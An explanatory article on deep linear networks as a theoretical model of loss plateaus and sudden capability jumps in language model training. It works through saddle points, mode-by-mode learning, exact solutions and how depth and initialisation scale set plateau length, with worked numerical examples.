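# Deep linear networks as a model of plateaus and sudden jumps in language model training

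## What is a deep linear network, and what is it meant to explain?

A deep linear network is a neural network that multiplies its input by several trainable matrices, with no activation function between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the network has little practical use as a predictor. Theorists study it for how it learns. When it trains from small random weights, its error typically barely changes for a long time, falls quickly, then levels off again. The equations behind this pattern can be solved exactly in special cases, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the standard solution in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Language models also go through plateaus and sudden gains during training, and much of the interest in deep linear networks comes from the hope that both patterns have the same explanation.

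### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function to each entry of the result, and passes the output to the next layer. ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

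Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, such as the squared difference. The gradient lists how steeply the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Theorists mostly work with gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, in which each weight w follows a smooth curve given by dw/dt = −∂(loss)/∂w. Many results about gradient flow carry over to gradient descent with finite steps (Cohen and Razin, 2024, *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*).

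A language model is also a neural network, usually a transformer, in which components called attention heads let each position in a text use information from earlier positions. Pretraining uses a large body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for one in a thousand. Gradient descent, or some refinement of it, then adjusts the weights. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) call this self-supervised training because the correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

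### Two matrices that act as one

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the deep linear network as

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂ W₁ x,

where each W is a matrix of weights and L, the number of matrices, is at least 2. Take L = 2. Let W₁ have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and W₂ the rows (1, 0) and (3, 1). The input (1, 1) becomes (3, 1) after the first matrix and (3, 10) after the second. The product W₂W₁ has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 7), and it takes (1, 1) to (3, 10) in one go. The same holds for every other input.

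With a ReLU between the two matrices, the input (−1, 1) becomes (1, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and the output is (1, 4). The opposite input (1, −1) becomes (−1, −1), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), so the output is (0, 0). A linear map always sends opposite inputs to opposite outputs, so no single matrix can produce both results.

The loss is not convex in the weights, because the weights multiply each other, although the squared error of a single matrix is convex in its entries. A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Suppose the data come from the map with rows (1, 2) and (3, 7), so that the weights above have zero loss. Flipping the sign of all eight weights leaves the product of the two matrices unchanged, so the loss is still zero. Halfway between these two settings, every weight is zero and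 the network outputs zero for every input, so the loss is positive and exceeds the average of the two losses.

Cohen and Razin give a short, general argument that the loss of a deep linear network cannot be convex unless the zero map happens to be the best answer. When all the weights are zero, the gradient is also zero, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other matrices as factors. If the loss were convex, any point with zero gradient would be a minimum, so the zero map would have to be the best answer.

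### Splitting a task into modes

The order in which a deep linear network learns depends on the singular value decomposition, which breaks any matrix into independent pieces. Each piece pairs one input direction with one output direction and has a strength, its singular value. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1) sends (1, 1) to (6, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, 2). Both inputs have length about 1.41, and the outputs have lengths 6 and 2, so the matrix stretches the inputs by factors of about 4.24 and 1.41. Because the two inputs are at right angles, and so are the two outputs, these factors are the singular values. The matrix is the sum of the two pieces, one with rows (3, 3) and (0, 0), the other with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1).

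Saxe and colleagues apply the decomposition to the input-output correlation matrix. To build this matrix, they multiply each output number by each input number and add up the products over all the training examples, so a large entry means that an input and an output tend to go together. Each piece of the matrix is a mode, and its singular value s is the mode strength. If the matrix above summarised a dataset, the strong mode would describe how the first output grows with the sum of the inputs, and the weak mode how the second output grows with their difference. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, in which case the correlation matrix contains everything about the data that affects training. In their exact solution, the network learns the modes separately, and it learns stronger modes sooner.

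### A flat place that is not the bottom

A linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by ab. If the target is to multiply the input by 1, the loss is (1 − ab)². Its slope is −2b(1 − ab) with respect to a and −2a(1 − ab) with respect to b. At a = b = 0 both slopes are zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, even though the loss is 1 and the minimum is 0. Moving to a = b = 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.980, while moving to a = 0.1, b = −0.1 raises it to 1.020. A point like this, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, is called a saddle point.

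Training near the saddle point is slow because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. Start at a = b = 0.01 and take gradient descent steps of size 0.1:

| Steps | Loss with two weights, (1 − ab)² | Loss with one weight, (1 − w)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.753 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 0.007 | below 0.00001 |

The right-hand column shows the ordinary linear model, started from w = 0 with the same step size. It makes its fastest progress on the first step. Writing the same map as a product of two numbers is enough to create a plateau, a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes before it falls faster.

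A network with many modes has many saddle points, and training can pass near several of them in a row. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes these saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which the function the network computes grows more complex from one saddle point to the next and the loss curve alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops. Mathematicians have proved this for linear networks in certain settings and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific training data. Proving it for whole training runs remains an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

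### Three things people call a jump

Writers on language models use "jump", "breakthrough", "phase transition" and "emergence" loosely. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) treats the last three as synonyms. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) found that some studies apply "emergent" to any ability that nobody explicitly trained, whether or not it arrived suddenly. The two quantities plotted in a graph of a jump matter a good deal for the linear theory.

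The closest match is a plateau and then a drop in the training loss over training time. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean example with a one-layer transformer. The model read 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each of which depended on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits was odd or even. The total loss alternated between long plateaus and sharp falls, and each fall came when the model learned the rule for one output bit.

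A single ability can also improve suddenly during training, even when the total loss shows no sign of it. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training. When the model had to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. Most of those checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a rise that looks sudden may have taken up to 1,000 steps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that such jumps are frequent and that averaging the loss over all the data hides them.

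*Sudden Drops in the Loss* locates a breakthrough in any measured quantity f at the time t when [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)] is largest, for a chosen interval Δ. This is where the curve bends upward most sharply. The formula gives a time even for a curve that bends only gently, so it can't be used to show that a breakthrough happened, only to estimate when.

Other jumps appear when performance is plotted against model size, where each point is a separate model, usually at the end of its training. Wei and colleagues made these jumps famous in 2022 as "emergent abilities", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the scoring. If a model must get ten tokens in a row right to earn any credit, an increase in per-token accuracy from 80% to 95% raises its score from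 11% to 60%. The jump may disappear on a smoother measure, such as cross-entropy.

That objection does not apply to every case. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures, and the clusters remained when the scoring used a continuous loss. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score rose more gradually. Researchers usually train one model per size, so they can see a sudden jump in performance when only the probability of success has changed.

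The linear theory applies directly to plateaus in the training loss and to sudden gains in one ability during a run, because its equations follow one network through time. Applying it to jumps across model sizes requires a further link. Baherwani and colleagues supply a plausible one, finding that larger Pythia models acquired the repetition ability earlier on average and that some small ones never did. If every run stops at the same step, an ability that larger models acquire sooner will look like one that exists only above a certain size. But the equation for a and b can't explain why larger models acquire it sooner. Grokking is a different phenomenon, in which performance on unseen data improves suddenly after the training loss has converged.

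### Why study a model that nobody would deploy

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should exhaust models like this before they turn to activation functions. They compare this approach to physicists treating a cow as a sphere. In their view, the essential feature of a deep network is that its layers multiply each other, so the size of one layer sets how fast the next one changes. They call this the dynamical feedback principle, and the table above shows the smallest example of it. If a deep linear network reproduces a phenomenon, then the phenomenon doesn't require activation functions or anything specific to language.

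Their most relevant evidence is a test on a two-layer ReLU network that had to learn many parity tasks, some far more frequent in the data than others. They modelled the network as a sum of terms aₖbₖgₖ(x), where gₖ is a function that already solves task k. Once fitted to the first task, the model predicted well when the network would learn the others. It also tracked how many tasks the network learned with more data or more units, so the approach can cover jumps that appear as the dataset or network grows, when the tasks and their frequencies are known. However, the linear model was given the functions gₖ, which the ReLU network had to discover.

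Simon and colleagues argue more broadly that deep learning is unusually well suited to study through simple models, because researchers can record every weight and gradient. Physicists relied on the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in the same way, long before anyone could compute the behaviour of complicated matter. Deep linear networks share several properties with real networks, including loss surfaces dominated by saddle points and a tendency to learn some parts of a task well before others. Simon and colleagues concede that language models are so complicated that a full theory will take considerable time, but they hope for theories of the parts in the meantime. They also point out that theory already helps engineers carry settings such as the learning rate from small models to large ones.

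Nam and colleagues accept that some phenomena may require nonlinear activations. Simon and colleagues list a general solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning as the first open problem of the field. Their analogy between the deep linear network and the hydrogen atom is slightly too generous, because hydrogen is a real atom that obeys the same laws as all the others, whereas a deep linear network lacks the nonlinearity that every language model has.

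### Similar curves and common causes

The claim that deep linear networks and language models produce similar training curves is easily confused with the claim that the linear network's mechanism, slow growth of small weights near a saddle point, also causes the plateaus and jumps in language models.

Saxe and colleagues had good evidence from the start that deep linear networks learn similarly to nonlinear ones. The curves from their exact solution were reasonably close to those from a simulated network with a nonlinear activation function, tanh, on the same task, but they warned that this agreement was "likely to be problem dependent".

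The similarity between deep linear networks and language model training is weak evidence that one explains the other, because other theories predict much the same pattern. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) collects several. Networks tend to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, which gives a similar ordering. In another model, language models acquire discrete skills, starting with those used most often in the data.

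Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from a Pythia checkpoint that had an ability into the previous checkpoint, which lacked it, and recovered most of the missing performance. In their synthetic tasks, pushing the attention heads towards the correct pattern almost eliminated the plateau. These results are strong evidence that forming attention patterns is the bottleneck, at least for simple abilities in models below a billion parameters. They do not explain why the patterns take so long to form, and a saddle point could still be the reason. In the linear account, the length of a plateau depends on the strength of the next mode and on the initialisation scale, the typical size of the starting weights. An experimenter can change either one and check whether the length of a transformer's plateau changes by the predicted amount.

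## How does a two-layer linear network learn one mode at a time?

Saxe and colleagues use a short calculation to derive how a plateau's length depends on the mode strength and the initialisation scale. They write down the equations for both weight matrices, change to coordinates that follow the modes, and find starting weights from which each mode grows without affecting the others. This leaves two equations for two numbers per mode, which they solve exactly.

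### The equations for the two matrices

Take a network that computes W₂W₁x, with a loss equal to half the squared error summed over the training examples. Gradient flow then gives

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁K)

dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁K)W₁ᵀ.

C is the input-output correlation matrix, and K is the input correlation matrix, built the same way from the inputs alone. The superscript ᵀ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. One unit of time t corresponds to 1/η steps of gradient descent with step size η.

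The bracket is the part of the task that the network has not yet learned. C holds the correlations between inputs and correct outputs, and W₂W₁K holds the correlations between inputs and the network's own outputs. Each weight matrix changes at a rate proportional to the bracket times the other weight matrix, as in the network with two weights. The data affect training only through C and K, so two datasets with the same C and K produce the same training. Multiplying out the bracket gives products of three weights, so the equations are nonlinear although the network is linear.

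Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, so K is the identity matrix and the bracket simplifies to C − W₂W₁. Engineers can meet this assumption by whitening the data, which means applying a linear transformation that removes the correlations and equalizes the variances.

### Cooperation within a mode, competition between modes

The singular value decomposition writes C as USVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions of the modes, the columns of U are their output directions, and S has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting W₁ = AVᵀ and W₂ = UB into the equations gives

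dA/dt = Bᵀ(S − BA)

dB/dt = (S − BA)Aᵀ.

A and B describe the same network's weights in terms of modes rather than individual inputs and outputs. The entry of BA in row j and column i is how strongly input direction i affects output direction j. Training has to raise the diagonal entries to the singular values and bring the others to zero.

Let aᵢ be the list of weights from input direction i to the hidden units, and bᵢ the list of weights from the hidden units to output direction i. The equation for aᵢ is

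daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)bᵢ − Σ(aᵢ·bⱼ)bⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other modes j, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up. The equation for bᵢ is the same with a and b exchanged.

Saxe and colleagues call the first term cooperation and the second competition. While mode i is too weak, the cooperation term moves aᵢ in the direction of bᵢ and bᵢ in the direction of aᵢ, so both grow and come to point the same way. If signal from input direction i leaks into output direction j, the competition term turns aᵢ away from bⱼ. For example, with two hidden units, if a₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the leak is 0.6 and the competition term moves a₁ in the direction (−0.36, −0.48).

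A network with k hidden units can represent at most k modes. If there are more, it learns the k strongest. Any other selection of modes is a saddle point.

### A start that removes the competition

The competition terms make the equations hard to solve from arbitrary starting weights. Saxe and colleagues avoid these terms by giving each mode its own direction rᵢ in the hidden layer, at right angles to all the others. They set aᵢ = a·rᵢ and bᵢ = b·rᵢ, where a and b are numbers that can differ between modes. In the simplest case, mode 1 uses only the first hidden unit, mode 2 only the second, and so on.

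Every product aᵢ·bⱼ between different modes is now zero, so the competition terms vanish. The remaining term moves aᵢ and bᵢ only along rᵢ, so training that starts exactly in this arrangement never leaves it. Theorists call such a set of weights an invariant manifold.

Setting up this start requires the singular value decomposition of the task, which already contains the solution that training is meant to find, so it isn't a practical way to train a network. The aligned start matters because it approximates a small random start.

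Each mode now obeys its own pair of equations:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab).

These are the equations of the two-weight network with one hidden unit, except that the target is now s. Both a² and b² change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so a² − b² stays constant throughout training. Suppose that s = 1 and training starts at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Then a² − b² stays at 0.08 while ab grows to 1. The weights end almost equal, at about a = 1.02 and b = 0.98, although a started three times as large as b.

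Now let u = ab, the strength with which the network currently represents the mode. The product rule gives du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, a² + b² is 2u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it reaches the limit of its food supply. As long as u is far below s, it grows like e²ˢᵗ. A mode twice as strong grows at twice the exponential rate. But the growth is proportional to u itself, so a mode that starts near zero gains almost nothing in absolute terms for a long time. Near the end, the factor s − u brings the growth to a halt. The full solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

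u(t) = s·e²ˢᵗ / (e²ˢᵗ − 1 + s/u₀),

where u₀ is the starting strength. Setting u = s/2 gives the half-learning time, ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), or about ln(s/u₀)/(2s) for a small start.

A single matrix learns all the modes at the same time. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) solves this case for comparison. The strength w of a mode obeys dw/dt = s − w, so it rises from zero as s(1 − e⁻ᵗ) and reaches half its final value at t = 0.69, whatever s is. The two-layer network learns the modes in order because its equation has an extra factor of u.

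### Three modes from two starting sizes

In this example, the task has three modes, with strengths 4, 2 and 1. For two values of u₀, the table shows when each mode reaches half its full strength and, in brackets, when it passes 10% and 90%.

| Mode strength s | Half-learning time from u₀ = 0.001 | Half-learning time from u₀ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 (0.76 to 1.31) | 1.90 (1.63 to 2.17) |
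| 2 | 1.90 (1.35 to 2.45) | 3.63 (3.08 to 4.18) |
| 1 | 3.45 (2.36 to 4.55) | 6.91 (5.81 to 8.01) |

Reducing u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 almost doubles the waiting times but doesn't change how long each rise takes, which is ln(81)/(2s), or about 2.2/s. From u₀ = 0.001, the second mode begins to rise almost as soon as the first has finished, and the third begins before the second has finished. From u₀ = 0.000001, the gaps between successive rises are about 0.9 and 1.6.

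The loss is half the sum of (s − u)² over the three modes, plus any error that no linear map could remove. Without that error, the loss starts at about (16 + 4 + 1)/2 = 10.5. Learning the strongest mode reduces it by 8 to 2.5, learning the next reduces it by 2 to 0.5, and learning the last brings it to 0. The early drops are therefore the largest.

From the smaller start, the loss is still 10.49 at t = 1. It falls to 2.49 by t = 2.3 and then plateaus briefly, reaching only 2.41 at t = 2.7. The next plateau is clearer, with the loss falling only from 0.49 at t = 4.5 to 0.45 at t = 5.5. From the larger start, the loss stays high briefly and then falls without another pause, from 5.01 at t = 1 to 1.87 at t = 1.5, 0.77 at t = 2 and 0.25 at t = 3. The network still learns its modes in order of strength, but the loss curve no longer has separate steps.

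So a drop looks sudden only compared with the wait before it. With the larger starting strength, the weakest mode's rise from 10% to 90% strength takes up 48% of the total time it needs to reach 90%. With the smaller starting strength, that share is 27%. Saxe and colleagues prove that the share tends to zero as the starting strength does. It shrinks slowly because the wait grows only logarithmically as the starting strength falls, so a clean staircase needs either a very small starting strength or modes of very different strengths. Adding more matrices considerably changes how the waiting time depends on the starting strength.

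### Why a half-trained network can believe that salmon fly

The 2018 paper uses the solution to model how children learn categories. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to predict its properties. In earlier simulations, nonlinear networks separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items, much as children learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Saxe and colleagues show that a two-layer linear network must learn in this order too if its data form a hierarchy, because the broader distinctions have larger singular values.

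Their smallest example has four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and seven properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, and the two plants share a third. Each item also has one property of its own. The strongest mode describes what all the items have in common. The next distinguishes animals from plants, and two weaker ones distinguish canary from salmon and oak from rose. The singular values of these modes are in the ratio 2.65 to 1.73 to 1 to 1.

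The network's answer to whether a salmon can fly is on a scale from 0 for no to 1 for yes. One of the four items flies, so the first mode contributes 0.25. One of the two animals flies, so the second mode adds 0.25. The answer returns to the correct value of 0 only when the network learns the third mode, which separates canary from salmon and contributes −0.5. Between learning the second mode and the third, the network is more wrong about whether salmon fly than it was before training, even though its total loss has fallen throughout. In a single matrix, the three contributions grow together and always cancel, so this error never appears.

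Children also hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, for instance that worms have bones, and the paper offers the network's behavior as an explanation. The match is qualitative, and Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that the phenomena a linear network can capture "barely scratch the surface of semantic cognition". Regardless of the psychology, the example shows that one answer can get worse and then abruptly better while the total loss only falls.

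### Does a random start behave like the aligned one?

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula in 2013 on a larger hierarchy. They used 32 input patterns at right angles to one another, each with 1,000 output features. They generated each feature by passing a value from the top of a branching tree down five levels, with a 10% chance of flipping its sign at each branch. They trained networks with 32 hidden units from small random weights, with a starting mode strength of about 0.000001, and plotted seven of the modes.

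The linear networks followed the sigmoids reasonably well, even though their random weights were not aligned with the task. For the tanh networks, whose curves were also close, Saxe and colleagues measured how much of each mode was present in the correlations between the inputs and the network's outputs. They compared the simulated half-learning times with the predicted ones over 100 random starts, and attributed the delays to competition between modes and to the activation function. This is good evidence that the aligned start is a fair substitute for a small random one. It does not test the assumption about the inputs, because the 32 patterns were designed to satisfy it. The tanh result also might not hold for other tasks, because small weights keep tanh in its nearly linear range, and another task might push it out of that range sooner.

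A small random start works because the two lists of weights become nearly equal long before either is large enough to affect the loss. Early in training, all the products of weights are tiny, so the equations reduce to daᵢ/dt = sᵢbᵢ and dbᵢ/dt = sᵢaᵢ. The sum aᵢ + bᵢ then grows like eˢᵗ, and the difference aᵢ − bᵢ shrinks like e⁻ˢᵗ. By t = 1/s, the difference has already fallen by a factor of about 7.4 relative to the sum. For a network with one input and one output, Nam and colleagues show that the difference between a hidden unit's two weights shrinks by exactly the same factor as their sum grows, throughout training and from any starting weights.

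In a wide hidden layer, random directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so different modes start with little overlap. This process does not remove that overlap, but competition between modes reduces it.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call the early phase silent alignment. They find that in a two-layer linear network with one output and whitened inputs, the weights align by a time of about 1/s, but the loss doesn't fall until around ln(s/σ²)/s. Here σ sets the size of the starting weights, so a small enough σ separates the two events. They saw the same sequence in a ReLU network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones in whitened images. They tracked alignment with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel had aligned with the task by about t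 = 50, and the loss began to change at about t = 300.

The network can therefore change internally while the loss is on a plateau. However, the kernel's turning and the fall in loss were less separated in time when Atanasov and colleagues left the images unwhitened. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the kernel has to keep turning while the loss falls.

### Exact solutions from other starting weights

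The sigmoid is exact for a two-layer linear network that trains by gradient flow on squared error, with whitened inputs, aligned modes and a = b. Saxe and colleagues relax the whitening condition by allowing unequal input variances, as long as the inputs vary along the same directions as the modes. If the variance along a mode's input direction is d, the equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s − du). The mode settles at s/d instead of s, but its early growth rate is still 2s. If the directions do not match, the modes interact and the formula no longer holds. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) addresses the general case for networks with one output.

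*Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) solves the case where the modes are mixed at the start rather than aligned, building on a method that Kenji Fukumizu published in 1998. The method stacks the two weight matrices into one matrix Q and tracks QQᵀ, which contains the network's overall map W₂W₁ as one of its blocks. QQᵀ obeys a matrix Riccati equation, a relative of the logistic equation with matrices in place of numbers, which has an explicit solution. Braun and colleagues compared their formula with simulations of 50 random networks, and the discrepancy shrank as they reduced the learning rate.

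Braun and colleagues' solution confirms that when the initial weights are small and random, the loss falls in steps and the modes interfere very little. With intermediate initial weights, interference can grow, peak at about the time a mode is half learned, and then die away. With large initial weights, the loss falls exponentially, without steps. The solution still requires whitened inputs and layers that are "zero-balanced", meaning that W₁W₁ᵀ equals W₂ᵀW₂ at the start. For a single mode, this means a² = b².

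Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, relax the balance condition. They allow W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ to be any multiple λ of the identity matrix, which for a single mode means b² − a² = λ. The effect is easy to see in the pair of equations for a and b. Since (a² + b²)² = λ² + 4u², the equation for u becomes

du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²)·(s − u).

With λ = 0, this is the logistic equation again. If λ is large, the square root stays close to |λ|, and u approaches s exponentially at a rate that does not depend on s. The plateau and the order of learning both disappear. Even u₀ = 0 causes no delay. With a = 1 and b = 0, the network outputs zero, but b immediately starts growing at rate s. The plateau occurs only when both layers are small, so a small output alone does not produce it.

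Imbalance also matters when a network has to unlearn something. Suppose it has learned ab = −s with a = −b, and the target changes to +s. In the exact solution, a = −b continues to hold while both weights shrink to the saddle point a = b = 0, where they stay. Braun and colleagues found that simulations escape because rounding errors push the weights off the line a = −b, but only after a severe slowdown. With any nonzero λ, the weights can't reach the saddle point, because a² − b² is zero there and training never changes its value. Dominé and colleagues prove that relearning then succeeds.

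It is less clear how well λ-balanced weights describe an ordinary random start. Dominé and colleagues prove that under common initialisation schemes, each entry of W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ approaches the corresponding entry of λ times the identity as the layers grow wider together. The matrix as a whole can still differ substantially from λ times the identity, because small errors in many entries can add up. Saxe and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that the squared singular values of a random Gaussian matrix stay spread out at any width. Some directions in the hidden layer can therefore remain far from balanced, however wide it is.

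Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, avoid the balance condition by starting from independent Gaussian weights and calculating the average loss in the limit of very large networks. They expand the loss as a power series in time and track its terms with diagrams like those physicists use for particle interactions. Their complete solution covers a model in which both layers share the same weights and the target is the identity matrix. This solution describes learning from realistic random weights, but it has no sequence of modes to predict because all the singular values of the identity are equal.

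## What sets the length of a plateau near a saddle point?

In the two-layer example above, making a mode's starting strength a thousand times smaller only doubled the wait before the network learned it. With three matrices, the same change makes the wait ten times longer, and with five matrices, about 63 times longer. The effect is larger in deeper networks because the loss is flatter around their saddle points.

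### Saddle points as unfinished solutions

Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989, under some conditions on the data and layer widths, that every local minimum of a two-layer linear network is a global minimum. They conjectured the same for deeper linear networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the conjecture for squared error, for networks of any depth and any layer widths. So when the gradient is zero, a deep linear network is at either a global minimum or a saddle point. Kawaguchi also extended the result to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that whether a unit is active doesn't depend on the input, which removes most of what a ReLU does.

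*Deep linear neural networks with arbitrary loss* (2017) extends the result from squared error to differentiable convex losses, including cross-entropy, as long as no hidden layer is a bottleneck. The paper also shows that differentiability matters by constructing a convex loss with a kink that gives even a two-layer linear network a bad local minimum.

*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys results on saddle points for networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the output. Wherever the gradient is zero in these networks, the overall map is the target map with some modes missing and the rest at full strength. The loss there is half the sum of the squared strengths of the missing modes.

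In the earlier example with modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, this gives eight possible loss values, from 10.5 with all three modes missing to 0 with none missing. Training from a very small random start passes near only three of the seven kinds of saddle point, at losses of 10.5, 2.5 and 0.5. A network that learned its weakest mode first would pass near the saddle points at 10 and 8 instead of those at 2.5 and 0.5, but the strong modes grow too fast for this to happen from such a start.

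Many weight settings share the same missing modes, but some are much harder to leave than others. For example, a model with three weights a, b and c and loss ½(s − abc)² has zero gradient and loss ½s² whenever two of the weights are zero. At a = 1 and b = c = 0, raising b and c by a small amount δ each lowers the loss by about sδ². At a = b = c = 0, raising all three weights by δ lowers it by only about sδ³. For s = 1 and δ = 0.01, these decreases are about 0.0001 and 0.000001.

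A saddle point is strict if the second derivative of the loss is negative in some direction, as it is at a = 1 and b = c = 0. The saddle point where all three weights are zero is non-strict, because every second derivative there is zero. Kawaguchi proved that two-layer linear networks have only strict saddle points and that deeper linear networks always have some non-strict ones. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) shows how to tell the two kinds apart at any depth, using the ranks of partial products of the weight matrices.

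Gradient methods almost never end up at a strict saddle point, but this guarantee doesn't cover non-strict ones. Wendin and Altafini warn that training near non-strict saddle points can slow down so much that it stops prematurely.

### From a logarithm to a power

How long the escape takes follows from a single equation. Suppose that a network has D matrices, that the modes are aligned as in the two-layer solution, and that every layer represents a mode with the same weight w. The mode's strength is then u = w^D. The gradient for each weight contains the product of the other D − 1 weights, so

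dw/dt = w^(D−1)·(s − w^D),

and by the chain rule

du/dt = D·u^(2−2/D)·(s − u).

*The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) states the equation in this form. With D = 2 it is the logistic equation, and with D = 1 it becomes du/dt = s − u, which has no plateau.

Let ε be the starting value of w, the layer scale. Near the saddle point w^D is negligible, which leaves dw/dt = s·w^(D−1). With two matrices, w grows like ε·e^(st) and reaches 1 at about

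t = ln(1/ε)/s.

With three or more, 1/w^(D−2) falls at the steady rate (D − 2)s from its starting value of 1/ε^(D−2). It reaches zero, and the approximation breaks down, at

t = 1/((D − 2)·s·ε^(D−2)).

The table gives both estimates for a mode of strength 1. For a mode of strength s, the escape times are the table's values divided by s. The last column, which comes from the full equation, shows how long the mode takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength.

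| Matrices | Escape time from ε = 0.1 | Escape time from ε = 0.01 | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 333 | 333,333 | 1.6 |

Solving the full equation from ε = 0.1 gives half-learning times of 2.3, 9.1, 49.7 and 333, close to the estimates. Atanasov and colleagues derive the same power law for networks with one output, and it matches their numerical solutions.

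Depth greatly lengthens the wait and slightly shortens the rise. With two matrices and ε = 0.1, the rise takes about as long as the wait, so it doesn't look like a jump. With five matrices, the rise takes up about half a percent of the total time. But the long wait depends on small initial weights. Starting from ε = 0.5, a network with five matrices reaches half strength in about 2.5 units of time. The law also applies only to linear networks under gradient flow. Activation functions, gradient noise and optimisers such as Adam and Muon can all change the wait.

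Depth also makes it easier to get a clean staircase. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) shows that a two-layer model needs exponentially small starting weights to learn in separate stages, whereas a deeper one needs only polynomially small weights. For example, suppose one mode has 90% of the strength of another, and we want the weaker mode's layer weight to still be below 0.1 when the stronger mode has finished growing. By the equations for w, the weaker mode's weight has reached ε^0.1 by then if there are two matrices, so ε must be below 10⁻¹⁰. With three matrices it has reached only 10ε, so ε = 0.01 is small enough.

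### How small is small in a wide network?

In a real network, which has many units in each layer, whether the starting weights count as small depends on the number of units. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, draw the weights at random with variance N^(−γ), where N is the width of the hidden layers. They calculate the distance from the starting point to the nearest global minimum and to the nearest saddle point. As N grows, the result changes abruptly at γ = 1.

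For a two-layer network with N = 10,000, their formulas give the distances below, up to constant factors. The last column describes their results from training networks with four matrices at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000.

| Regime | Typical starting weight | Distance to a minimum | Distance to a saddle point | Plateaus in wider networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy (γ = 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | disappear |
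| Mean-field (γ = 1) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | keep about the same length |
| Saddle-to-saddle (γ = 1.5) | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | get longer |

Suppose a network has one input, 10,000 hidden units and one output, and has to raise its output by 1. If the starting weights are about 0.1, each one needs to move by only about 0.0005, or half a percent of its size, because the effects of these changes add up across the hidden units. If the starting weights are about 0.001, they have to grow roughly tenfold before the network can produce an output of 1.

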